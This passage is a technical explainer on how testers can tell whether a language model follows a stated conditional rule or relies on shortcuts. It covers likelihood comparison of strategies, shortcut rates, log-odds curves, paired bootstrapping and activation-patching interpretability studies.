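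The HOLD/SHIP rule and its four rivals ("amount only", "unverified only", "always SHIP" and "alarming wording") can be paired in ten ways. The table shows how many of these pairs give different answers on each of the eight kinds of order.

| Kind | Order | Strategies that answer HOLD | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high, unverified, alarming note | 4 of 5 | 4 |
| 2 | high, unverified, calm note | 3 of 5 | 6 |
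| 3 | high, verified, alarming note | 2 of 5 | 6 |
| 4 | high, verified, calm note | 1 of 5 | 4 |
| 5 | low, unverified, alarming note | 2 of 5 | 6 |
| 6 | low, unverified, calm note | 1 of 5 | 4 |
| 7 | low, verified, alarming note | 1 of 5 | 4 |
| 8 | low, verified, calm note | 0 of 5 | 0 |

Kinds 2, 3 and 5 score highest, and together they give each of the five strategies a different pattern. But a model that answers HOLD whenever the note is calm would also get these three right, and the calculation didn't account for that strategy because it wasn't on the list. Using the calculation to discard useless items, such as kind 8, is safer than using it to cut a test down to the few highest-scoring items.

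### Comparing likelihoods

Models slip, so their answers rarely match any strategy perfectly. Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, describes a method by Bröder and Schiffer that allows for this. It assumes that a person using a strategy departs from it at a constant rate, and asks how probable the observed choices would be under each strategy. If the slip rate is ε and *m* of *n* answers match a strategy's predictions, the probability of the answers, called the likelihood, is

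*L* = (1 − ε)^*m* × ε^(*n* − *m*).

Suppose a tester gives a model 20 orders with high totals from verified customers, and the model answers SHIP to 15 and HOLD to 5. The stated rule predicts SHIP every time, so 15 answers match it. "Amount only" predicts HOLD every time, so 5 match. With a slip rate of 10%, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

(0.9¹⁵ × 0.1⁵) / (0.9⁵ × 0.1¹⁵) = 9¹⁰,

or about 3.5 billion to one in favor of the rule.

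That figure is much weaker evidence for the rule than it seems. A model that followed the rule but slipped 10% of the time would make about two mistakes in 20, and would get 15 or fewer right only about 4% of the time. The rule therefore explains the answers poorly, and it comes out ahead only because the alternative explains them much worse. Tossing a coin for each order explains them almost as well as the rule does, since the answers are only about twice as likely under the rule.

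The ratio of 3.5 billion also depends on the assumed slip rate. If the tester instead gives each strategy the slip rate, up to 50%, that best fits the answers, the rate is 25% for the rule and 50% for "amount only", which is equivalent to guessing. The ratio then falls to about 14.

"Always SHIP" and "unverified only" also fit these 20 orders as well as the rule does, so the test needs orders for which each rival gives a wrong answer. Suppose the tester adds 20 high and 20 low orders from unverified customers, all with calm notes, and the model answers HOLD to 18 of the high orders and 1 of the low ones.

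| Explanation | Matches: high, unverified | Matches: high, verified | Matches: low, unverified | Total of 60 | Likelihood ratio in favor of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | 18 | 15 | 19 | 52 | |
| Amount only | 18 | 5 | 19 | 42 | 9¹⁰ |
| Always SHIP | 2 | 15 | 19 | 36 | 9¹⁶ |
| Unverified only | 18 | 15 | 1 | 34 | 9¹⁸ |

The rule now beats every rival in the table. Its overall fit also looks fine, because a model with a 10% slip rate would make eight or more mistakes in 60 about a quarter of the time. But five of the eight mistakes are on high orders from verified customers, so a tester should check the fit for each kind of order as well as overall.

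### When none of the listed rules fits

Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, criticize strategy comparisons for ignoring how well the winning strategy fits overall and for treating all errors as random. Suppose ten of the 20 verified orders had alarming notes, and all five mistaken HOLD answers were on those ten. Five random errors would all land on those orders less than 2% of the time, so the note is probably affecting the model's answers.

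The list should therefore include "none of these". A simple check is to accept the best strategy only if its slips are no more common than expected and are spread evenly across the kinds of order. Otherwise, the tester reports the model as unclassified and looks for an explanation. The model may be mixing strategies. A model that follows the rule on three-quarters of orders and uses only the amount on the rest, with the same 10% slip rate, would produce the 15 SHIP answers between five and six times as often as one that always follows the rule. Because the tester chose that mixture after seeing the answers, the tester needs a fresh set of orders to confirm it.

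*Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) reports a case in which leaving out a rival explanation would have led to the wrong conclusion. The researchers trained small models on documents containing conflicting values and measured whether repeating a value made the models more likely to choose it. Some models that appeared to follow the majority on this measure were actually choosing by position, and two of them reached 98% of the accuracy that position alone could give. The researchers labeled another model "neither" because it used neither position nor the intended method.

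### The shortcut rate

The shortcut rate is the proportion of conflict items on which a model gives the answer that a particular shortcut predicts. If *a*ᵢ is the model's answer to item *i* and *s*ᵢ is the shortcut's answer, the rate over *n* items is

(number of items with *a*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ) / *n*.

Accuracy shows how often the model was right, and the shortcut rate shows whether its wrong answers were the ones the shortcut would give.

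*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* used this measure in September 2026 with shortcuts the researchers had planted. They trained small models, with about 10 million parameters, to evaluate arithmetic expressions and keep only the last digit. In one task, the model works out an inner result, squares it twice and adds another number. During training, the researchers chose the added number so that the final answer always equaled the inner result. If the inner result is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, whose last digit is 1, and adding 2 gives 3 again. A model could therefore copy the 3 and skip the remaining steps. In the test, the added number might be 7. The correct answer is then 8, but the shortcut still gives 3.

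The researchers compared a model that saw all the previous working with one that saw only the current step, which hid the shortcut from it. Each model answered 300 familiar items and 300 items on which the link between the shortcut and the answer was broken. All figures are percentages.

| Planted shortcut | Full view: correct on familiar items | Full view: correct after the break | Full view: shortcut rate | Restricted view: correct after the break |
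|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an inner result | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
| Copy a hidden intermediate number | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Add the first three inner results | 100.0 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| Add the last three inner results | 100.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
| Add the positions of results equal to 0 | 100.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 | 97.0 |
| Check if the answer's position is odd or even | 100.0 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |

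The full-view model was nearly perfect on familiar items, so its training had given no sign of a problem. After the break, a model guessing digits at random would match a numerical shortcut about 10% of the time, but the observed rates were 70% to 99%. The restricted-view model got most of the same items right, so the items weren't too hard for a network of that size.

The rates also show how many answers the shortcut doesn't explain. When the shortcut was to add the last three results, at least 19% of the full-view model's answers matched neither the correct answer nor the shortcut's answer. The model may have made mistakes in computing the shortcut or used something similar to it.

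The last row is less informative because the answers were yes or no. Every wrong answer was also the shortcut's answer, so the shortcut rate is 100% minus the accuracy. HOLD/SHIP answers have the same limitation, and a model that guessed at random would have a shortcut rate of 50% on conflict items.

A third possible answer solves this. Each order could carry a red, a blue and a green code, and the rule could be "If the total is over 500 and the customer is not verified, answer with the red code; otherwise answer with the blue code." For an order over 500 from a verified customer, the rule gives the blue code and "amount only" gives the red one. A model that answers with the green code is using neither, and a model that picks codes at random will answer with the green code a third of the time.

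Free-text answers need a similar category. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) gave models evidence that supported one answer and a chain of reasoning that supported another. The researchers counted a response as following one source only if it matched that source's answer and not the other's. They put responses that matched both or neither in a separate group, so a reply that mentioned both answers did not count as evidence for either.

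### Does the condition decide the answer or only add weight?

A model can get all eight kinds of order right by adding up evidence instead of checking each condition, as in the earlier weighted-sum example. If a total over 500 and an unverified customer each count for one point, a model that answers HOLD above 1.5 points always gives the same answer as the rule. A test that uses only yes/no features therefore can't show whether the model is adding points or checking each condition.

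Some other rules do not have this problem. No weighted sum of two yes/no features can compute "HOLD if exactly one of the conditions is met". An order that meets neither condition scores zero and must not be held, so the cut-off must be zero or higher. Each feature's weight must exceed the cut-off on its own, so the two weights together exceed it as well, and an order that meets both conditions would wrongly be held.

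For HOLD/SHIP, the tester can vary the amount over a wide range and look for a total large enough to outweigh the customer's status. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can detect a weighted sum even before the answer changes, by plotting the log-odds of HOLD:

*s* = ln(probability of HOLD / probability of SHIP).

A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a score of 2 means HOLD is about seven times as likely as SHIP. If verification decides the answer, the curve for verified customers stays flat below zero. If verification only makes SHIP more likely, the curve rises with the amount just as it does for unverified customers, but is lower.

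Log-odds are better than percentages for this comparison. Adding 2 to the score raises a 50% chance of HOLD to 88%, but raises a 98% chance only to 99.7%. The effect of a constant weight would therefore look much larger in some places than in others on a plot of percentages.

### Varying the distance to the car wash

Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the car-wash question, where the unstated condition is that the car has to be at the car wash. They put the destination at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and measured the log-odds of "walk" over "drive". For comparison, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where distance is a good basis for choosing between walking and driving. They calculated the log-odds directly from the probabilities of the two answer words, so the models did not write out any reasoning first.

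If the condition decided the answer, the car-wash curve would favor driving at every distance. In the table, positive scores favor walking.

| Model | Score at 10 m, car wash | Score at 10 m, coffee | Prefers driving from, car wash | Prefers driving from, coffee | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.8 | 26.7 | 1 km | 10 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 13.8 | 200 m | 1 km | −4.9 |
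| Qwen3-14B | 11.8 | 17.8 | 500 m | 3 km | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9 | 8.4 | 2 km | 5 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.4 | 6.1 | 1 km | 3 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3 km | never | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | 0.9 | 10 m | 500 m | −2.5 |

Every model was more likely to choose driving when the errand was washing the car, but six of the seven were still more likely to choose walking at short distances. Each model's two curves had similar shapes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The correlation was also at least 0.80 for every model when the errand was buying gas or replacing a flat tire.

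GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, so its answers alone would suggest that it applied the condition. But its car-wash curve still sloped like its coffee curve. Its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 meters away, so a modest shift toward driving was enough to produce the right answer for the car wash at every distance.

Li and colleagues describe the shift as roughly constant, which fits some models better than others. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap between the curves was 1.9 at 10 meters and 2.0 on average, but for Qwen3-8B it was 8.8 at 10 meters and 4.9 on average. A high correlation doesn't show that the gap is constant, because two curves can rise and fall together while the gap between them changes. The finding that distance still affected the answers despite the condition is better supported.

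A slope is also weaker evidence of a shortcut in the car-wash question than in HOLD/SHIP. At 100 kilometers, a person has two good reasons to drive, so a model might reasonably be more confident in that answer. A verified customer's total is irrelevant under the HOLD/SHIP rule, so any slope there shows that the model is wrongly giving weight to it. The car-wash condition is unstated, so these results don't show how the same models would treat a condition written in the prompt.

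The model's answer to the comparison question needs to change as the quantity being varied changes. Li and colleagues varied how much time a person would save by moving a very heavy object alone, but no model switched answers even in the comparison version, so they couldn't tell whether the condition had changed the effect of the time saved. In HOLD/SHIP, the tester should first check that the model ships cheap orders from unverified customers and holds expensive ones.

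### When an average hides two behaviors

A tester who can't see the model's probabilities can estimate them by asking about each order many times and using the proportion of HOLD answers. If a model holds 30% of verified orders costing 2,000, it may have about a 30% chance of holding each one, or it may always hold the same 30% because of some other detail in them. Asking about each order ten times separates these cases, because most orders will get a mixture of answers only in the first.

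Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found a mixture of this kind. They gave six vision-language models a blurred picture of a marker on a ruler and a sentence that gave a slightly different position, as a range. They used the models' estimates to calculate how much weight each model gave the picture. The average weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, but between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A weight of 0.3 often meant that a model copied the sentence on most trials and read the picture on the rest, instead of blending the two.

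Psychologists have had a similar debate about the balance scale. If children use rules, problems of the same type should be equally hard for everyone using the same rule. If children add up weighted evidence, problems with a bigger difference between the two sides should be easier. Hofman and colleagues compared statistical models of both ideas. A model with separate rules best fit the answers of 779 children who took a paper test. For 808 children who played an online version with a time limit and rewards, the best model included both distinct groups of children and an effect of the size of the difference. The two samples also differed in age, so the change of format may not be the only cause, but the same task can evidently produce answers that look more or less rule-like.

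### Errors near the boundary

Sasaki and colleagues used another continuous measure to study which of two quantities a model considers larger. They defined the margin between two quantities as the difference between their logarithms after conversion to the same unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, it is

log₁₀(1.10) − log₁₀(1.20) ≈ −0.04.

The sign of the margin shows which quantity is larger, and its size shows how far apart they are. Across 5,000 comparisons, models were usually right when the margin was large, but their accuracy dropped sharply near zero. This drop alone doesn't show that the models used a shortcut, since a model that converted the units correctly but imprecisely would also make most of its mistakes on close comparisons.

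The researchers therefore tested which cues best predicted how strongly a model preferred one quantity over the other. For each set of cues, they fitted a regression on 20,000 comparisons and tested it on 5,000 new ones. The measure of fit, *R*², is the proportion of the variation in the preferences that the cues account for. A value of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Close" means a margin of at most 0.2, so the larger quantity is less than 1.6 times the smaller one.

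| Cues | *R*², all comparisons | *R*², close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Which number is larger, and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All the heuristic cues together | 0.886 | 0.687 |

Across all comparisons together, the true margin predicts the model's answers nearly as well as the two simple cues do. When one length is a thousand times another, the cues and the correct method usually give the same answer, so most of these comparisons are agreement items. In close comparisons with different units, the larger number goes with the smaller unit, so the cues conflict. On those items, the two cues still predict most of the variation in the model's answers, while the true margin predicts almost none.

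The 0.022 is not strong evidence by itself, because the margin hardly varies among close comparisons and so could not explain much variation even in a model that converted units properly. The 0.763 is stronger evidence. The model's preferences varied considerably on these items, and knowing only which number and which unit were larger was enough to predict most of it.

The general pattern held for the other models and units in the study, which covered seven Qwen and Olmo models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered immediately, and a model that writes out the conversion first may behave differently. A regression can compare only the cues the researchers thought of, and a cue that predicts an answer may not cause it. Sasaki and colleagues tested for causation separately by intervening on the models' internal states.

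For HOLD/SHIP, the tester could similarly predict the log-odds of HOLD from the total, the customer's status and the wording of the note, then check whether the total or the note still predicts the answer among verified customers. If the model is following the rule, neither should predict it.

### Error bars for paired items

The two items in a pair share most of their wording, and repeated answers to one item respond to identical wording, so treating every answer as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. Bootstrapping by pair avoids this. For a test with 100 pairs, the tester draws 100 pairs at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. The tester calculates the selectivity of this new set and repeats the process, perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these selectivity values gives the 95% confidence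 interval.

On CORE-100, the set of 100 car-wash-style scenarios, Llama 4 Scout had a selectivity of 0.41, based on seven answers to each version of each scenario. If all 1,400 answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.36 to 0.46. When Li and colleagues resampled whole scenarios, the interval ran from 0.31 to 0.51, about twice as wide.

Repeating the same items can't remove most of this uncertainty. For *N* items with *k* runs each, the variance of the average score is

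σ²(between items) / *N* + σ²(within items) / (*N* × *k*).

Running each item more times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from a model changing its answer to the same item. If a model always gets some items right and always gets the others wrong, that uncertainty is already zero, and only new items will help. A few runs per item can still show whether the model is erratic or consistently wrong.

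A clustered interval can also change a conclusion when researchers repeat an experiment. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) first found that training a model and letting it reason helped less together than their separate effects would suggest. When the researchers presented the items in a new form, they estimated this difference at −3.4 percentage points, with an interval from −6.8 to +0.1, and reported that the finding had not replicated. One shortcut they had detected in the original items also disappeared in the new version, while another became stronger. A tester should therefore write a second version of the items before concluding that a model relies on a shortcut.

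### Consistency across runs and variants

A model that is right 97% of the time may be unreliable on a few items or slightly unreliable on all of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 136 families of easy questions. Each family has four variants that test the same skill, and each of 18 models answered every variant six times.

The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each, making 16 correct answers in a row. If *c* of the six answers to a variant are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

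C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *c*. One mistake in six reduces this from 1 to 5/15, or a third. The family's score is the product of the figures for its four variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each answer would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The observed average is higher, which means the mistakes were concentrated in certain families and the models answered most of the others reliably.

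These results are weak evidence about written rules, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the error rates don't apply to easy questions in general. But the scoring method suits HOLD/SHIP. A family could consist of one triple with four different notes, and the model would pass only if it answered every order correctly on every run.

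### How many items are enough

A few conflict items are enough to rule out a model that always uses a shortcut, but showing that a model hardly ever uses one takes many more. If a model makes mistakes at a rate *p*, the chance that it makes none on *n* independent items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves reasonably possible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

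For 100 items, *p* is about 3%, so a model with a perfect test score could still make around 300 mistakes on 10,000 orders of the same kind. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 items without a mistake, and lowering it to 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

The items must all be different. Ten orders repeated ten times each do not count as 100, since a model that handles those ten correctly will probably do so every time. Each kind of order also needs its own calculation. A test with 300 correct answers may include only 20 high orders from verified customers, and 20 correct answers are still consistent with an error rate of about 14% for those orders.

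## Checking inside the model whether the condition is computed

Different procedures can give the same answer on every item in a test. For example, a model that adds up points for a high total and an unverified customer can answer all eight kinds of order the same way as a model that checks each condition. If two procedures agree on every possible input, the difference may not matter to someone who only wants the rule followed. But a tester can't try every input, and the model might use a cue that nobody thought to vary. A tester with access to the model's internal states can look for evidence that the model works out whether the condition holds and uses the result.

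### Copying an internal state into another run

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. Activation patching copies some of a model's internal numbers from one run into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with an example about landmarks. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the state of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's state with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

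The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of patches that change the model's answer. *Test, then Route* also uses a graded measure called recovery:

*R* = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_donor − LD_base)

LD is the log-odds of one answer over the other. The donor run supplies the copied state and the base run receives it. If the log-odds of HOLD are −4 in the base run, 4 in the donor run and 2 after patching, *R* is 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch did not change the log-odds, and 1 means it moved them to their value in the donor run.

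Suppose a tester copies a state from the model's run on an order for 820 by an unverified customer into its run on the same order by a verified customer, and the answer changes from SHIP to HOLD. This change alone doesn't show whether the copied state represents the customer's status, the fact that both conditions hold, or just the word HOLD.

### Searching for a named variable

A fact is often spread across many of a model's internal numbers, and each number may help represent many facts. Researchers therefore look for a subspace, which is a set of weighted combinations of the numbers. They begin with a small program with named variables, such as "over 500" and "unverified", then search the model for a subspace that behaves like each variable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". The best-known method, distributed alignment search, finds the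 subspaces by training.

For example, take two orders that should both ship: one for 820 from a verified customer, and one for 140 from an unverified customer. If you copy the value of "unverified" from the second order to the first, the program has a high total and an unverified customer, so it returns HOLD. If the tester has found the right subspace, copying only its contents from the second run into the first should make the model answer HOLD too. The model can't get HOLD by copying the second order's answer, which was also SHIP.

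Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model and the program give the same answer.

### Two comparisons in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, used this method on a conditional rule. They told Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

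The researchers wrote four programs that all solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone could not distinguish them. The table shows the highest interchange accuracy they found for each program, along with the approximate score for a randomly chosen subspace.

| What the program keeps track of | Best accuracy | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
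| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range, to compare with the price | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits together, as one range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca's mistakes limit how often it can match a perfect program, so 0.86 is about as high as one could expect. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca represents the two comparisons as separate yes/no variables.

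They also tested whether a subspace found in one setting worked in another. For the comparison with the lower limit, a subspace found with the range 5.49 to 8.49 worked about as well with 2.51 to 5.51 (0.94 and 0.95). For the program with both comparisons, accuracy was still 0.83 when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". The subspaces must therefore represent something more general than a particular price or the word "Yes".

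On 1,000 items that Alpaca got wrong, interchange accuracy still reached 0.71. The researchers suggest that the model used the same mechanism on these items and narrowly missed the right output. If so, the errors did not come from a different shortcut, which would be hard to tell from the answers alone. However, the method can only compare programs that the researchers thought to write.

### Condition or answer word?

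*Test, then Route* (August 2026) examines whether a model's internal state represents the condition or the answer. The main rule is "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat." Each prompt contains this rule, eight worked examples and a new number.

If you copy a state from a run with the number 3 into a run with the number 7, the answer may change from "dog" to "cat". The copied state could represent either "the condition is false" or "cat". To find out which, the researchers combined two numbers with two versions of the rule, making four prompts. They copied states from the last three prompts in the table into the run on the first prompt.

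| Prompt | Condition | Its own answer | Answer after copying, if the state represents the condition | Answer after copying, if the state represents the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, 7 | true | dog | – | – |
| Original rule, 3 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, 7 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, 3 | false | dog | cat | dog |

The swapped rule requires "cat" for numbers over 5 and "dog" for the rest. The last two prompts therefore pair "true" and "false" with the opposite answer words from the original rule. Copying "false" from the last prompt should produce "cat", because the rest of the receiving run still uses the original rule, whereas copying the word "dog" should leave the answer unchanged.

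The researchers copied the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the English results reversed between layers 22 and 23. At layers 20 to 22, states from the swapped rule with 7 never changed the answer, while states from the swapped rule with 3 changed it 97% to 100% of the time. From layer 23, the states with 7 changed it 99% of the time and the states with 3 never did. So the state at the last token represents the condition first and the answer word just afterward.

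The full experiment covered 18 combinations of model and language, with Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B each tested in six languages. Before running it, the researchers decided that a combination would pass if, at the chosen layer, the swapped rule with 3 flipped at least 60% of answers and the swapped rule with 7 flipped at most 20%. Seventeen combinations passed. Qwen3-8B in Tamil failed because the swapped rule with 3 flipped 57% of answers. The researchers used the layer where the original rule with 3 had the most effect, but that prompt flips the answer whether the state represents the condition or the word. At an earlier layer, the Tamil results also met the standard.

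A patch could also change an answer by scrambling the model's state, so the researchers counted a flip only if "dog" and "cat" together kept at least 30% of the probability. Patching in states from unrelated items flipped only about 4% of answers.

The state might instead represent the number itself, which later layers then compare with 5. Copying the state at the number's own position had the most effect at layers 14 and 15, and none by layer 20. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model compares the number with 5 early and then passes the result to the last token. The researchers say that copying between rules with different thresholds would show which explanation is right. For example, a tester could copy a state from a run with the number 6 and the rule "greater than 7" into a run with 8 and "greater than 5". The answer should become "cat" if the state represents "false", but stay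 "dog" if it represents 6, because 6 is greater than 5.

The eight examples also make it unclear where the model gets the rule. It could infer from them that high numbers go with "dog" without using the sentence that states the rule. Comparing prompts that have only the examples with prompts that have only the sentence would help separate these sources.

The researchers got similar results with three possible answers and with action words such as "block" and "allow". They also found a middle-layer site for other conditions, including whether a letter is a vowel. For those conditions, they changed only the input and not the rule, so those results distinguish the condition from the answer word less clearly.

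The experiment used only items on which the model answered all four prompts correctly, so it shows how these models represent a condition when they get the answer right, not what happens when they fail. *Test, then Route* suggests that reading the condition from the middle layers could reveal when a model judges the condition correctly but acts against it. A tester could look for this in a model that answers HOLD to an order for 820 after the threshold rises to 1,000.

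Finding where a model stores its judgment about the condition also doesn't show how it reached that judgment. A model that decided an order was suspicious because of the customer's alarming note could store that judgment in the same place. Conflict items are still needed to find out what determines the judgment.

### No reusable site for choosing the answer

After judging the condition, a model has to select the corresponding answer. The researchers looked for a subspace that did this for any pair of answer words. They trained one to switch between "dog" and "cat" at the layer where the answer word first appeared. In all three models, it switched the answer every time on new items with those words, but at most 1.3% of the time when the words were "fox" and "owl".

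In Gemma-3-4B, the subspace did transfer to prompts in Tamil and Chinese, with success rates of 97% to 100%, as long as the answers were still "dog" and "cat". It seems tied to those words rather than to the language of the rule.

Training on a single pair might not push the search toward a general mechanism, so the researchers trained another subspace on "dog/cat" and "block/allow" together. It worked perfectly on both pairs but less than 1% of the time on "fox/owl". On "flag/approve", which is closer in meaning to "block/allow", success ranged from 0% to 46% depending on the size of the subspace.

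This failure shows why a perfect score on the trained pair is weak evidence. Without the test on new words, the researchers would have reported a general answer-selecting mechanism in all three models. Such a mechanism could still exist, because the search covered only small linear subspaces at one position, and the mechanism could be spread over several places or have a more complicated form.

### Separate cues for numbers and units

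The rule about numbers over 5 needs one easy comparison. Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m takes more work, and internal evidence suggests that models use a less direct method for it. Sasaki and colleagues found in regressions that separate number and unit cues predicted models' preferences well. They also tested those cues by intervening on the models' internal states.

They compared two main ways of dividing up the problem. A model could put both quantities on a common scale and then compare them, or it could compare the numbers and the units separately and then combine the results. In logarithms, if *r* is the number and *s* is the size of the unit, the two methods are

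(log *r*₁ + log *s*₁) − (log *r*₂ + log *s*₂)

and

(log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂).

Both methods, carried out exactly, give the right answer for every pair of quantities, but interventions can still tell them apart. Suppose question A compares 300 cm with 2 cm, and question B compares 5 cm with 8 m. If you combine the number comparison from A with the unit comparison from B, the first number is 150 times the second and its unit is 100 times smaller, so the first quantity should come out larger. If you instead combine the first quantity from A with the second from B, you are comparing 3 m with 8 m, so the second should come out larger.

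The researchers trained subspaces for each account and measured how often the model's answer changed as predicted. In a version that matched the questions and target answers across accounts, Qwen3-4B-Base gave these results for metric lengths, averaged over three layers. Chance is about 0.5.

| Variables | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difference in numbers, difference in units | 0.891 |
| Two quantities on a common scale | 0.808 |
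| Difference in numbers, identity of each unit | 0.805 |
| Two numbers and two units, all separate | 0.777 |

The first account also did best across most layers in the other models the researchers tested this way. When they swapped the inputs to the two subspaces, or used random subspaces of the same size, accuracy fell to about chance, so the accuracy depends on the learned match between variables and subspaces.

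Adding the exact difference in numbers to the exact difference in units gives the correct answer, so an accuracy of 0.891 doesn't mean that the model used a faulty shortcut. The evidence for heuristics comes from the interventions combined with the models' errors on close comparisons, which followed coarse cues such as which number was larger. The common-scale account also scored well above chance, and Sasaki and colleagues accept that exact and heuristic methods may coexist in one model.

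### Arithmetic from many partial patterns

A comparison that looks like one step may depend on many smaller ones. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete short sums such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced each component's state with its state from an unrelated sum, a method called activation patching, to find the components that mattered most. These components accounted for 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance, by a measure based on how strongly it favored the correct answer.

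They then looked at individual neurons, each of which produces a single number. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the middle and late layers. One neuron responded strongly to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to patterns in just one of the numbers in the problem, such as whether it was even. None of these neurons could solve 226 − 68 alone, but together they could make 158 the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

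To test whether the patterns caused the answers, the researchers switched off one type of neuron at a time. Accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and usually fell less on other sums. They also switched off neurons chosen to match several patterns in each sum. In a study of Pythia 6.9B at different stages of training, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing the same number of important neurons chosen at random reduced it much less.

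Contrary to what the researchers expected, the sums Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons than the sums it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer. A model can therefore have many relevant patterns and still make mistakes because their combined effect is too weak.

This makes it harder to distinguish following a rule from using a shortcut. A model could use many patterns, each covering part of the range, to judge whether a total is over 500, and it could be right on nearly every ordinary order. Unusual totals and totals close to 500 would then be especially useful test items. However, people chose the neuron categories, and a neuron counted if it only partly overlapped with one. The models also tokenize several digits together, so models that tokenize each digit separately may work differently.

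### Searches that succeed too easily

A subspace can change a model's answer as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input, *x*. It has three internal numbers:

(*x*, 0, *x*)

The output is 0 times the first number, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The second number is always zero, so the input affects the output only through the third.

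Suppose we run the network with an input of 1 and patch in a combination of the first two numbers from a run with an input of 5. The internal numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the output for an input of 5 without changing the third number, which normally carries the input to the output. This works because the first number differs between the two runs, and patching the combination turns part of that difference into a change in the second number.

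The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John hands a bottle of milk to someone, so the correct ending is "Mary". They trained one direction in a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, and another in the residual stream. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. At 100%, the model on average no longer prefers the correct name.

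| What the researchers patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that should have no effect | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

Earlier work had found that this feed-forward layer contributes little to the task, and patching its whole state slightly increased the preference for the correct name. The learned direction still had a substantial effect, but most of that effect depended on a part of the direction with no connection to the output. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. The researchers therefore recommend searching the residual stream and confirming the results with other experiments.

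Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They note that the direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. They also tried removing the disconnected part from the third number in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the input. Changing the input from 1 to 5 then moved the output only to 1.8, so this test can rule out a genuine pathway. Makelov and colleagues prefer measuring log-odds to counting changed answers because several components may contribute to an answer, and one alone may be too weak to change it. Reporting both measures would show readers when a conclusion depends on which one is used.

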